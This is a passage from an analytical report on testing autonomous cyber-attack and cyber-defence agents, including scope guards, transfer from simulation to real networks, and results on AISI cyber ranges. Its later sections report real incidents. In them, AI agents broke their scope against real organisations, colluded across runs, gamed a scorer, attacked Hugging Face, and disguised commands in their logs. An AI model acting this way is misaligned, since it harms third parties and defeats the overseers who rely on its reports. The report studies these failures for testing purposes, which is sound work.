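Such a check also changes the calculation for the unknown target. Suppose it would recognise nine out of ten networks that differ from the replicas in a way that matters, and would stop the tool from acting there. In the worst case, the chance that the tool does harm is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.049, or about 6%, instead of 24%. The worst-case chance that it fails to stop the pumps is still 24%, because the tool can't stop them if the check prevents it from acting. The nine-in-ten figure is another judgement, and the planners would find it hard to justify, since a check can look only for differences that someone expected.

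Staying in scope is a separate matter, because a check on the harmful part of a program comes too late to enforce it. A program that spreads through the depot's office but activates only on the controller does no damage in the office, yet it has still broken its orders. In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Aitel (2016) complained that a draft of Bellovin's paper complicated its own task by using "cyber weapons" for both espionage and attack tools. The distinction matters at the depot because the agent can break its orders just by gaining access.

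An agent therefore needs a limit on every action. Developers can build one into the program that surrounds the language model. A guard (a short piece of fixed code) checks the destination of each action the model generates and blocks the action if that machine isn't on the list of permitted machines. Testers can examine the guard like any other program with fixed logic. With only two permitted machines, the list is short enough to check by hand.

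Suppose the agent tries to leave its scope in at most 4.9% of runs, and the guard fails to stop it in at most 0.1% of those runs. The chance that the agent gets out is then at most 0.049 × 0.001, or about 0.005%. Even if the testers knew nothing about the agent and assumed that it tried to get out in every run, the chance would be at most 0.1%. Because the agent is hard to test and the guard is much easier, most of the evidence for safety can come from testing the guard.

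This works only if the 0.1% is right for the attempts this agent makes. If testers measured it with random forbidden requests, it may be far too low for an agent that reads each refusal and tries something different. Fixed code fails when a request hits a gap, not by chance, and a persistent agent is good at finding gaps. Testers should therefore give the agent a reason to get past the guard, for example by making the permitted route fail, and let it keep trying.

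Even a guard that works perfectly can also let the agent reach machines that aren't on the list. The plant-data server is on the list, so the agent may send it commands, and one of those commands could make the server contact the engineer's computer. The guard would allow that command because it is addressed to a permitted machine. Developers can close this route by restricting the commands as well as the destinations, for instance by letting the agent only read pump data and send "stop" and "start". But the more they restrict the agent, the less it can adapt, and its ability to adapt was the reason for using it. If the server rejects the "stop" command, a tightly restricted agent has to give up, much as fixed-logic malware would.

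No restriction on destinations or commands protects the sprinklers, since "stop" is a permitted command and the controller is a permitted machine.

The guard also has to keep working for the whole operation. This is fairly easy if the agent runs on the attackers' own computers and every command passes through the guard before it is sent. It is harder with agents like those the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, which would copy themselves inside the target's network. Each copy would need a working guard that the copying software could not omit or change.

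## Experiments on moving agents from simulated to real networks

An agent's results on a copy of a network may not hold on the real one, even if it completes many runs without error. To measure how much performance carries over, researchers train an agent in one environment, move it to a more realistic one and compare its scores. The more realistic environment is usually another testbed, not a network in use.

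Most of the agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and gradually learns to favour actions that earn more. A defence agent might lose points for every machine an intruder controls and every machine it shuts down. Learning this way takes thousands of attempts, so researchers prefer simulators. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, report that an attack agent needed 7 to 20 days of training on an emulated network, but 6 to 26 minutes on average in a simulator of the same network.

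### Early attempts

The developers of CybORG, a simulator from 2021, wanted to train agents quickly and then test them on real systems. They paired it with an emulator in Amazon's cloud that offered the same actions, which kept the gap between simulation and reality small, according to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). But *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports that about a third of the early transfers to the emulator failed, even on a small network. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý report in *NASimEmu* (2023) that the developers never published the emulator and later stopped working on it.

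CybORG also hosts the CAGE challenges, an international competition for defence agents, and much of the later work used only the simulator. For example, *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) uses the fourth CAGE challenge because its alerts and uneven network segments resemble those of real networks, but the challenge is still a simulation.

Janisch and colleagues built a simulator and an emulator that accept the same commands. They trained an attack agent in the simulator, then ran it on an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The agent found and opened a protected file within 17 steps. This single run shows that transfer can work, but not how often it does.

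The Canadian project, CyGIL, went further by building its simulator automatically from an emulator's records. The simulator's probabilities are simple proportions. If *N*(*o*, *a*) is the number of times the agent took action *a* after observing *o*, and *N*(*o*, *a*, *o*′) is the number of times it then observed *o*′, the simulator uses

*P*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*) = *N*(*o*, *a*, *o*′) / *N*(*o*, *a*).

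If the depot's controller had accepted 18 of 20 "stop" commands under the same conditions, the simulated controller would accept 90% of them.

The agent's goal was to take control of the server that manages accounts for an entire network, one small enough to run on a laptop. The first simulator, built from 35.5 hours of emulator training, was too incomplete, and the agent trained in it averaged 26.5 points, while the best route earned 92. Li and colleagues ran that agent on the emulator for about an hour, added the new records to the simulator and trained another agent from scratch in four minutes. The new agent averaged 92 in the simulator and took the best route in all 50 emulator runs. With no failures in 50 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. That limit applies only to this network, which earlier agents had already explored for more than 8,000 steps.

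In Sweden, Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler studied when a defender should respond to an intrusion. Their *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) assumes an attacker who adapts to the defender and calculates when to trigger an automatic response or alert a person. A later paper in this line of work, *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), uses an emulated copy of a 64-server system to estimate the parameters of a mathematical model. It calls the copy a digital twin in the broad sense used in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), where the term covers any virtual replica of an operational system.

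Britain's Dstl funded a test in which contractors trained agents to defend a military communication network in a simulator called PrimAITE. Evaluators then moved the best agent to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and real hardware. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, the evaluators scored whether the network's users could still complete their missions, and ran the agent without any attack to see what harm it caused by itself. They found differences in how the two environments were configured, but their account includes no scores. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, cite a report of "some success" after a significant engineering effort.

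### Attack agents in a second simulator

By 2026, researchers were publishing agents' scores from before and after a move to a new environment. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attack agents in a simulator called CyberWheel and ran them in two others without retraining. Simulators represent networks and actions differently, so observations and actions had to be translated between them. One version used hand-written rules to match observations and actions to shared stages of an attack. Another added a learned adapter, a small neural network trained until a second network could hardly classify observations by the simulator they came from.

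The table shows the share of runs the agent won in CyberWheel and in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator. The NetSecGame figures come from three sets of 500 runs of at most 25 steps each.

| Method | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not applicable | 0.2% |
| No translation of meaning | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Rules and learned adapter | 60.5% | 45.2% |

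An agent that was almost perfect in its own simulator, CyberWheel, won less than half as often in a similar one. The adapter reduced the gap between the two scores from 51.7 points to 15.3, but only by making the agent worse in CyberWheel. Its score in the second simulator also fell slightly. Saika and colleagues present the smaller gap as a success, but a small gap means little by itself, since an agent that fails in both simulators has no gap.

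The adapter was more useful in CyberBattleSim, whose observations differ much more from CyberWheel's. With hand-written rules alone, the agent took over no machines and won none of 20 runs, while with the adapter it won all 20. An agent acting at random captured an average of 2.6 of the eight machines needed to win. The agent using only the rules did almost nothing because the translated numbers had the right format but the wrong meaning.

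### Defence agents on a 37-machine range

The strongest test of moving agents from a simulator to a cyber range used defensive agents. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested them on 37 virtual machines in Crate, a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The comparable earlier studies they found had used fewer than ten machines.

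In each two-hour run, an automated attack tool tried to spread through the network. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. At every time step, the defender received a penalty for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the defender had disabled, weighted by the machine's importance. In some runs, simulated staff sent emails, opened files and used internal websites.

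The team compared four defenders over 134 runs. One did nothing, and one responded to every alert by a fixed rule. The other two had learned in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. Five people experienced in reading security logs also tried the task. The simulator scores below come from *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same training procedure. Lower scores are better, and the range figures are for runs with simulated staff.

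| Defender | Simulator, perfect alerts | Simulator, 1% alert errors | Range, direct attacker | Range, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 81,009 | 81,336 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 6,147 | 61,653 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 6,501 | 62,453 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained on faulty alerts | 9,614 | 60,355 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

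The simulator runs lasted longer than the range runs and used different attackers, so only the order within each column is comparable. In the simulator, doing nothing led to by far the largest losses. On the range, it led to the smallest losses against the attacker that headed straight for its goal. That attacker took over few valuable machines, while the automated defenders kept disabling healthy ones after false alerts. An owner who relied on the simulator would have switched on a defender that caused greater losses than the attack did.

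This conclusion depends on how the owner values each kind of harm. With staff present, the best trained agent would do better than doing nothing only if losses to the direct attacker counted at least about 3.4 times as heavily.

Against the exploring attacker, the agent trained on faulty alerts had an average cost 2,278 lower than doing nothing, but this difference could easily be chance. Each combination of defender, attacker and staffing had only about eight runs, and the agent's costs had a standard deviation of 4,745. Against the direct attacker, its advantage over the other two automated defenders is much larger than the variation between runs.

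### Why the scores change

Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is the difference between the copy and the real network, including its users and attackers, and better virtual machines reduce only this part. The other comes from how designers turn a network into a learning problem, by choosing what the agent observes, what it can do, what earns a reward and how time is divided into steps.

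Many simulators assume that actions work. In NASimEmu's simulator, an attack succeeds whenever the matching software is present, although real software may have been patched or set up differently. On the emulator, connections sometimes dropped and attacks failed for no obvious reason. The agent usually repeated the failed step because nothing it observed had changed, which was enough to recover. If the step could never work, an agent that behaved this way would get stuck, and its repeated attempts would give defenders more chances to notice it. On the Swedish range, commands from the defender sometimes got lost, but the software treated them as successful and removed the machine from the agent's list.

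Simulated attackers and defenders often take turns, while on a real network everyone acts at once and some actions take much longer than others. The Swedish defenders checked for alerts every 30 seconds and took at most one action each time. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker had more time to spread while the defenders handled false alerts.

A simulator can also give an agent information that no monitoring tool could, such as exactly which machines an intruder controls. Hicks and colleagues call these "magic" observations. An agent can come to depend heavily on them. In the simulator, a 1% rate of false and missed alerts made the fixed rule's score ten times worse, raising it from 6,147 to 61,653. A typical training network had about 260 possible alerts, so this rate produced nearly three false alerts per step. On the range, the team estimated the false alert rate at 1.7% without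 staff and 3.3% with them.

Against the direct attacker, the presence of simulated staff raised the three active defenders' costs by 80% to 109%. In an early version of the range, the simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the team disabled that behaviour. Staff at the depot might likewise restart a machine while an attack agent is using it.

The opponents used in training are also often too predictable. NASimEmu has no active defender, so a high score there doesn't show that an attack would succeed against people who respond. Nyberg and colleagues trained defenders against attackers that searched a network in simple ways. All the defenders did significantly worse when tested in the simulator against an attacker that had itself learned from experience.

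### Measuring fidelity

Saika and colleagues point out that there is no agreed numerical measure of fidelity for cyber environments. Researchers can compare the layout of two networks, their responses to the same action, the behaviour of an agent in each, or the final results. A good match on one of these doesn't guarantee a match on the others.

Network layout is the easiest feature to compare, but it can be a poor guide to whether results will transfer. The Swedish simulator took its machines and accounts from the range's own inventory, yet it still ranked doing nothing incorrectly against the other defences. On the range, Nyberg and colleagues randomly removed machines from a list of three and found no significant effect on any defender's score. The attacker's strategy had the largest effect. None of the three machines was on the direct attacker's route, so removing a more important one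 might have changed the scores.

Saika and colleagues compared behaviour when they took their agents to an emulator. They counted how often each agent used each type of action and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. If *P* and *Q* are the proportions for two agents and *M* is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*),

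summed over the types of action. It is zero when the proportions are identical. The transferred agents scored 0.085 and 0.087 against an agent native to the emulator, compared with 0.111 for an agent that had not been adapted.

These figures are weak evidence that the transfer worked. They describe only the actions in winning runs, so they leave out how often the agents failed. Saika and colleagues also left a full test on the emulator for later. The measure ignores the order and destination of actions as well. If two agents at the depot each read pump data nine times and send one command, the divergence is zero even when one command goes to the controller, the other goes to the engineer's computer, and only one agent has followed its orders.

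Comparing results is a more direct test of a simulator. Four defenders form six pairs, and a useful simulator should at least predict which defender in each pair will score better. Guessing would get three pairs right on average. Against the direct attacker with staff present, the Swedish simulator predicted one pair correctly with perfect alerts and three with 1% alert errors. Against the exploring attacker, it predicted two with perfect alerts and four with alert errors. These counts are rough because some of the simulator scores were close together, but realistic alerts improved the predictions without any change to the layout. All the errors that remained with realistic alerts involved the defender that did nothing.

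For several rounds of the experiment, the attack tool barely worked, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the problem only when a defender that did nothing scored just as well. After that, they began each day with a run without any defender to check that the attack still succeeded. Testers of an attack agent could take a similar precaution by checking that the range's defenders can catch an intruder they should catch.

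### Training on varied networks

The two trained Swedish defenders provide the best evidence that varied training helps. They had the same design and trained for the same number of steps, but one learned from perfect alerts and the other from alerts with errors. On the range with staff present, the agent trained with errors had 56% lower costs against the direct attacker and 40% lower costs against the exploring one.

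The agent trained on errors had looked worse in the simulator with perfect alerts, where it scored 9,614 against the other agent's 6,501 (lower is better). Choosing between them on that score would have meant picking the wrong one. A drawback of training on errors was that the agent waited longer before acting and sometimes let the attacker take over more machines.

Most of the evidence for varying the layout comes from simulators. Nyberg and colleagues trained an attack agent on 15 versions of a network and tested it on 15 others. Its average penalty was 288 on the familiar versions and 301 on the new ones, where simple search methods had penalties of 717 or more. All 30 versions came from data about one range, so the result is stronger evidence that the agent can handle small changes than that it can handle another organization's network.

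An agent also needs a design that lets it benefit from varied training. Janisch and colleagues compared a conventional neural network, which gave each machine a fixed position in its input, with a much smaller one that processed every machine in the same way. Over six training runs, both did about equally well on the kinds of computer networks they had trained on, but the smaller one did better on unfamiliar layouts and sizes. After the British test, QinetiQ recommended more varied training, concluding that it could make agents more robust, but had not measured the effect.

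### Updating the copy

CyGIL's result supports adding new data from the target and shows that the choice of data matters. Ten days of random actions on the emulator did not produce a simulator good enough to train the best agent, but the records of an agent pursuing its goal did, because they covered the parts of the network relevant to that goal.

This is a problem when testing whether an agent stays in scope. When an agent in CyGIL's simulator tries something the records don't cover, the simulator substitutes the most likely outcome, which for an attack agent is often no change. If earlier agents at the depot had never entered the office, the office's simulated computers would behave like stubs that refuse every login, and more data from the permitted route would not correct this.

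CyGIL's network also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment supports filling gaps in a copy but only indirectly supports keeping the copy current. The Swedish defenders worked from a database of the network's machines, so they could handle added or removed machines without retraining. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a more literal form of updating, in which a defender copies the affected machines after an attack and tests recovery actions on the copies first.

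Each of these methods relies on the network owner's access, which an attacker usually lacks. CyGIL needed thousands of actions on the target, the Swedish agents needed software on almost every machine to report the machine's settings and alerts, and the incident-response system needs snapshots of the machines.

### From a testbed to somebody else's network

There is little published evidence on moving attack agents from simulation to running software. It includes one successful run on NASimEmu's ten machines and 50 on CyGIL's small network. Results for defence agents are only a partial substitute, because a defender has information about its own network and can try again after a mistake.

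The same people also controlled both environments in these experiments, so they could find out why a score had changed and correct the simulation. An armed force would then have to move its agent from its testbed to a network that somebody else built and is defending. The loss in performance between simulator and testbed can't be used to predict the loss in this second move, since the causes may be different. Language-model agents can avoid part of the first move because they don't need to learn each network in a simulator, but they still have to make the second.

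The attack studies also measured success without measuring scope, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would keep to its orders.

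## Tests of language-model agents on cyber ranges

Language-model agents need no training in a simulator, so researchers can run them directly on a cyber range. Many of the main published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. By late 2026, the best agents could take over a fairly well-protected copy of a company network. Far fewer tests have measured whether such agents stay in scope.

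### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, AISI's corporate range of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The builders planted weaknesses along a route for the agents to find. Nobody defended the network, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

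Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers there, so the failure is poor evidence about how it would handle industrial equipment. Similarly, if the depot agent never got past the plant-data server on a range, testers would not learn what it does to the pump controller.

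AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The machines ran automated protection software, and the builders planted no attack route. Agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models did so in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

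| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
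| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards against misuse, as an armed force presumably would.

The Zero Energy network was still easier to attack than its designers intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a fault in the router let the agents reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The builders had also turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly on their virtual machines. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment, and its software lacked the latest updates.

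AISI's builders knew what they wanted to build and had expert reviewers, yet the router fault made their range differ from the design in a way that helped the attacker. Anyone copying somebody else's network risks similar errors, and the depot's planners would find them harder to catch because they wouldn't have an original design to check their copy against.

### Budgets, time limits and tools

Academic ranges often give agents much less time. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents 1,148 small ranges. In each, an agent must break into three machines in order, and the run stops after 300 turns or one hour. The best of four models failed on nearly half of the ranges, even with extra information about the task. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for breaking into a website and 500 for moving through the network behind it, with a two-hour limit.

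GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours. A two-hour limit would have reduced its score from 12 out of 12 to zero.

Short time limits can also make an agent look more obedient than it is. Suppose the depot agent spends three hours trying the permitted route before it turns to the engineer's computer. A two-hour test would always end before the violation. Testers therefore need to let an agent run for at least as long as it could run in the real operation.

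The number of tokens an agent can use also affects its results. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 attempted six long tasks, separate from the ranges, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each. It solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the testing company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

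The program around the model can matter as much as the model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap surrounding program then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen ran this test itself, but AISI also expects better surrounding programs to raise the scores in its own tests. A score therefore applies only to one combination of model, surrounding program, tools and budget. If a contractor tests the depot agent with one set of tools and the operators add another, the old score may be far too low, and the agent may have new ways to leave its scope.

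### Model versions

Changing the model had the largest effect on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and its successor completed them all. An update that keeps the same product name can also matter. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version it received later finished in 6 of 10.

That difference alone is weak evidence. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of its ten attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

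A small improvement at each step can greatly raise an agent's chance of completing a long attack. If an agent has the same chance *q* of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, its chance of completing them all is *q*³². Raising *q* from 96.3% to 98.4% therefore doubles its chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why testers can't assume that a minor update to an agent will barely change its results.

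Updates also improve some skills and leave others unchanged. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of individual challenges.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

A commander who replaced the older model with the newer one would get an agent that breaks in more reliably but is no harder to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score on simulated network attacks also did not predict its results on Zero Energy, where it never succeeded. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, although it beat AISI's hardened range. Planners can't learn much from the word "hardened" unless the testers list the defences.

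An armed force that wants to keep its model from changing can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, though it will lag somewhat behind the newest models in ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so testers could afford more runs with GLM-5.2.

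### Differences between runs

The same agent's performance on the same range can vary widely between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took about a third of its median time and cost $50 instead of $168. This variation matters when an attack has to happen at a certain hour. If the depot's pumps must stop at midnight, an agent that always succeeds but takes anywhere from five hours to more than fifteen doesn't meet the requirement.

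Small samples also leave the success rate very uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, using the same calculation as for runs without a failure. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 counts only the runs that finished, so it could overstate the agent's reliability if difficult runs were more likely to stop early.

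Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as 2 of 10. AISI later reported 3 of 10 without explaining the change.

Larger samples are practical, but they take longer than for a quick tool. With twenty copies of a network and runs of 15.4 hours each, 59 runs would take about two days and 299 would take almost ten. At $168 each, the 299 runs would cost about $50,000, which is little for a military programme. Time is the tighter limit, especially if the supplier replaces the model every few weeks.

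*RangeFactory* gives each model one attempt at each range in each test condition, rather than ten attempts at one network. This provides better evidence about how results vary between targets, though the 1,148 ranges contain only 287 different attack routes, each placed in four network settings. It provides little evidence about how often an agent would succeed on a second attempt at the same range.

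Readers also have to check how a study counts success. *AgentCyberRange* reports Pass@3, which usually means that a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. For an attacker who gets only one attempt at the depot, the relevant figure is 30%.

Incomplete resets between runs can distort scores even when the runs use different models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target.

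### Adding defenders

On most of these ranges, nobody was trying to stop the attack. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to alerts. An agent could make easily detected mistakes for hours and still succeed, whereas at the depot a single alert might lead the staff to disconnect the plant-data server.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested attack agents with and without AI defenders. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker found every hidden flag (a piece of data that proves it got in) when there was no defender, but none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence scenario, the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker compromised from all 16 to none. In a business scenario, it slowed the attacker to a third of its undefended speed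 and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

Adding a defender did not always help. In the business scenario, a smaller model acting as defender detected the attacker ten times faster than the stronger defender had, but it didn't change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Testers who add a defender without regard to its ability could therefore get almost the same result as with none.

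The companies behind the study sell AI security tools and cyber ranges, so they gain if defenders look useful. The study's defenders repaired weaknesses as well as responding to the attack, and the figures don't separate the two effects. An attacker's planners could misjudge the agent if the range is defended differently from the depot. The agent would look too weak on a range with a strong AI defender if the depot has no security staff at night, and much too strong on an undefended range if the depot has a good team.

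### Measuring scope

AISI scores agents on completed steps or on capturing an administrator account, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues score them on flags or captured machines. These scores measure whether an agent reached a goal, but not the damage it caused on the way or how often it left its permitted area.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an agent on a real university network and instructed it not to access any address outside a list. Such instructions are easy to give, but finding out whether agents obey them takes a different kind of test.

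*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) consists of 30 tasks on web applications. In each task, the agent's goal is to find a secret code that it can reach only by breaking the rules, so an agent that follows them has to give up. In one task, the agent has an ordinary account at a help desk and must not change who owns a support ticket, but the code is in a ticket that the account can't read.

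The researchers ran eight models on each task, first without limits to measure ability and then with limits, for 2,160 runs in all. An agent can't get the code without breaking the limits, so any limited run that delivered it was a violation. This happened in 4.4% to 32.2% of the limited runs, depending on the model. A second AI system read the complete logs of the other runs and found 331 more in which the agent broke the limits but didn't deliver the code. Together, the two checks found violation rates of 13% to 66%.

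The researchers audited the second system and found that it had missed none of the 36 violations they checked but had flagged some runs that contained no violations, so the true rates may be slightly lower. A more important limitation is that these agents had no permitted way to succeed, and an agent that can reach its goal within the rules should break them less often. But the depot agent would also have no permitted way to succeed if the plant-data server rejected its instruction, so the high rates are relevant to the case that planners should worry about most.

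More capable models were not consistently better or worse at obeying limits. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points higher on obedience, while some models with very similar ability differed greatly in obedience. Overall, obedience did not differ significantly between limits given in a casual message and limits given as a formal list of rules. The depot's testers may therefore achieve little by rewriting an agent's orders in stricter language.

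AISI found violations on its own ranges by accident while comparing two ranges in July 2026. It ran seven models on one challenge, for 122 runs in total, with open internet access so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

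The 9 out of 43, about 21%, is not a good estimate of Mythos 5's general rate of straying. Most of the actions came from one long line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also never told the agents not to do these things. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to solve the challenge. This resembles *ScopeBench* but doesn't fully explain the straying, because agents also strayed in some runs where they had what they needed.

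The activity continued from 25 to 28 July before AISI's general security monitoring detected it. AISI has since decided to monitor such tests as they run and to block actions outside their scope. In a military test, an agent that escapes could also reveal the tool to the adversary.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, agents in a test at OpenAI attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent attacks a piece of software through a known flaw and retrieves a code as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

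These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 logs, which included the agents' written reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for another way to make the automatic scorer pass them. They soon worked out how to produce the correct codes without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their logs and reject codes obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which METR thought was a stronger motive than stealing answers.

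The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack quickly took part.

METR had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the logs, and it describes those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

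Standard methods for bounding the failure rate assume that runs are independent, but the agents in this incident shared discoveries and gave one another work. If one agent on a military range found a way into the office computers and told the rest, that discovery could lead to a violation in each of a thousand runs. Testers would need to check that agents can't communicate, including through any service they all use.

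A second problem is that an agent can disguise its actions in the logs. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 logs, about 7%, an agent had made the log show one command while the machine carried out another. The disguises METR found were small trials, and METR could have missed better ones. Testers should therefore record the depot agent's actions from the network and the target machines, using equipment the agent can't reach, and compare that record with the agent's own log.

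The incident is much weaker evidence about how often a military agent would stray. Only a small minority of the agents in the test joined this message board, and many were working on tasks they couldn't complete. They were also trying to satisfy a scorer, and a real operation might not have one. A military developer could use a different model, train it differently and put a fixed guard around it. But an agent whose permitted route fails at the depot would face a similar choice between giving up and breaking its orders, and no developer can assume that the same model will choose differently because it is labelled military.

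### Test awareness

A model has test awareness if it can recognise that someone is evaluating it. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass on the range but misbehave in real use.

METR's logs contain direct evidence that agents think about the evaluation and act on their beliefs about it. Some warned newcomers not to look at the codes because they expected the scorer to disqualify anyone who had seen one. METR used an AI system to search the agents' written reasoning and found that at least 20% of them were clearly interested in altering their logs. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. The estimated share therefore depends a good deal on the search criteria, and the searches can find only what agents write down.

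Neither figure shows how differently the agents would have acted if they had thought nobody was testing them. METR's agreed questions did not cover how the agents would behave in other circumstances. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional exercise, and called the evidence mixed. To measure the effect of such beliefs, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task in two settings, one it takes for a test and one it takes for real, and compare how often it strays.

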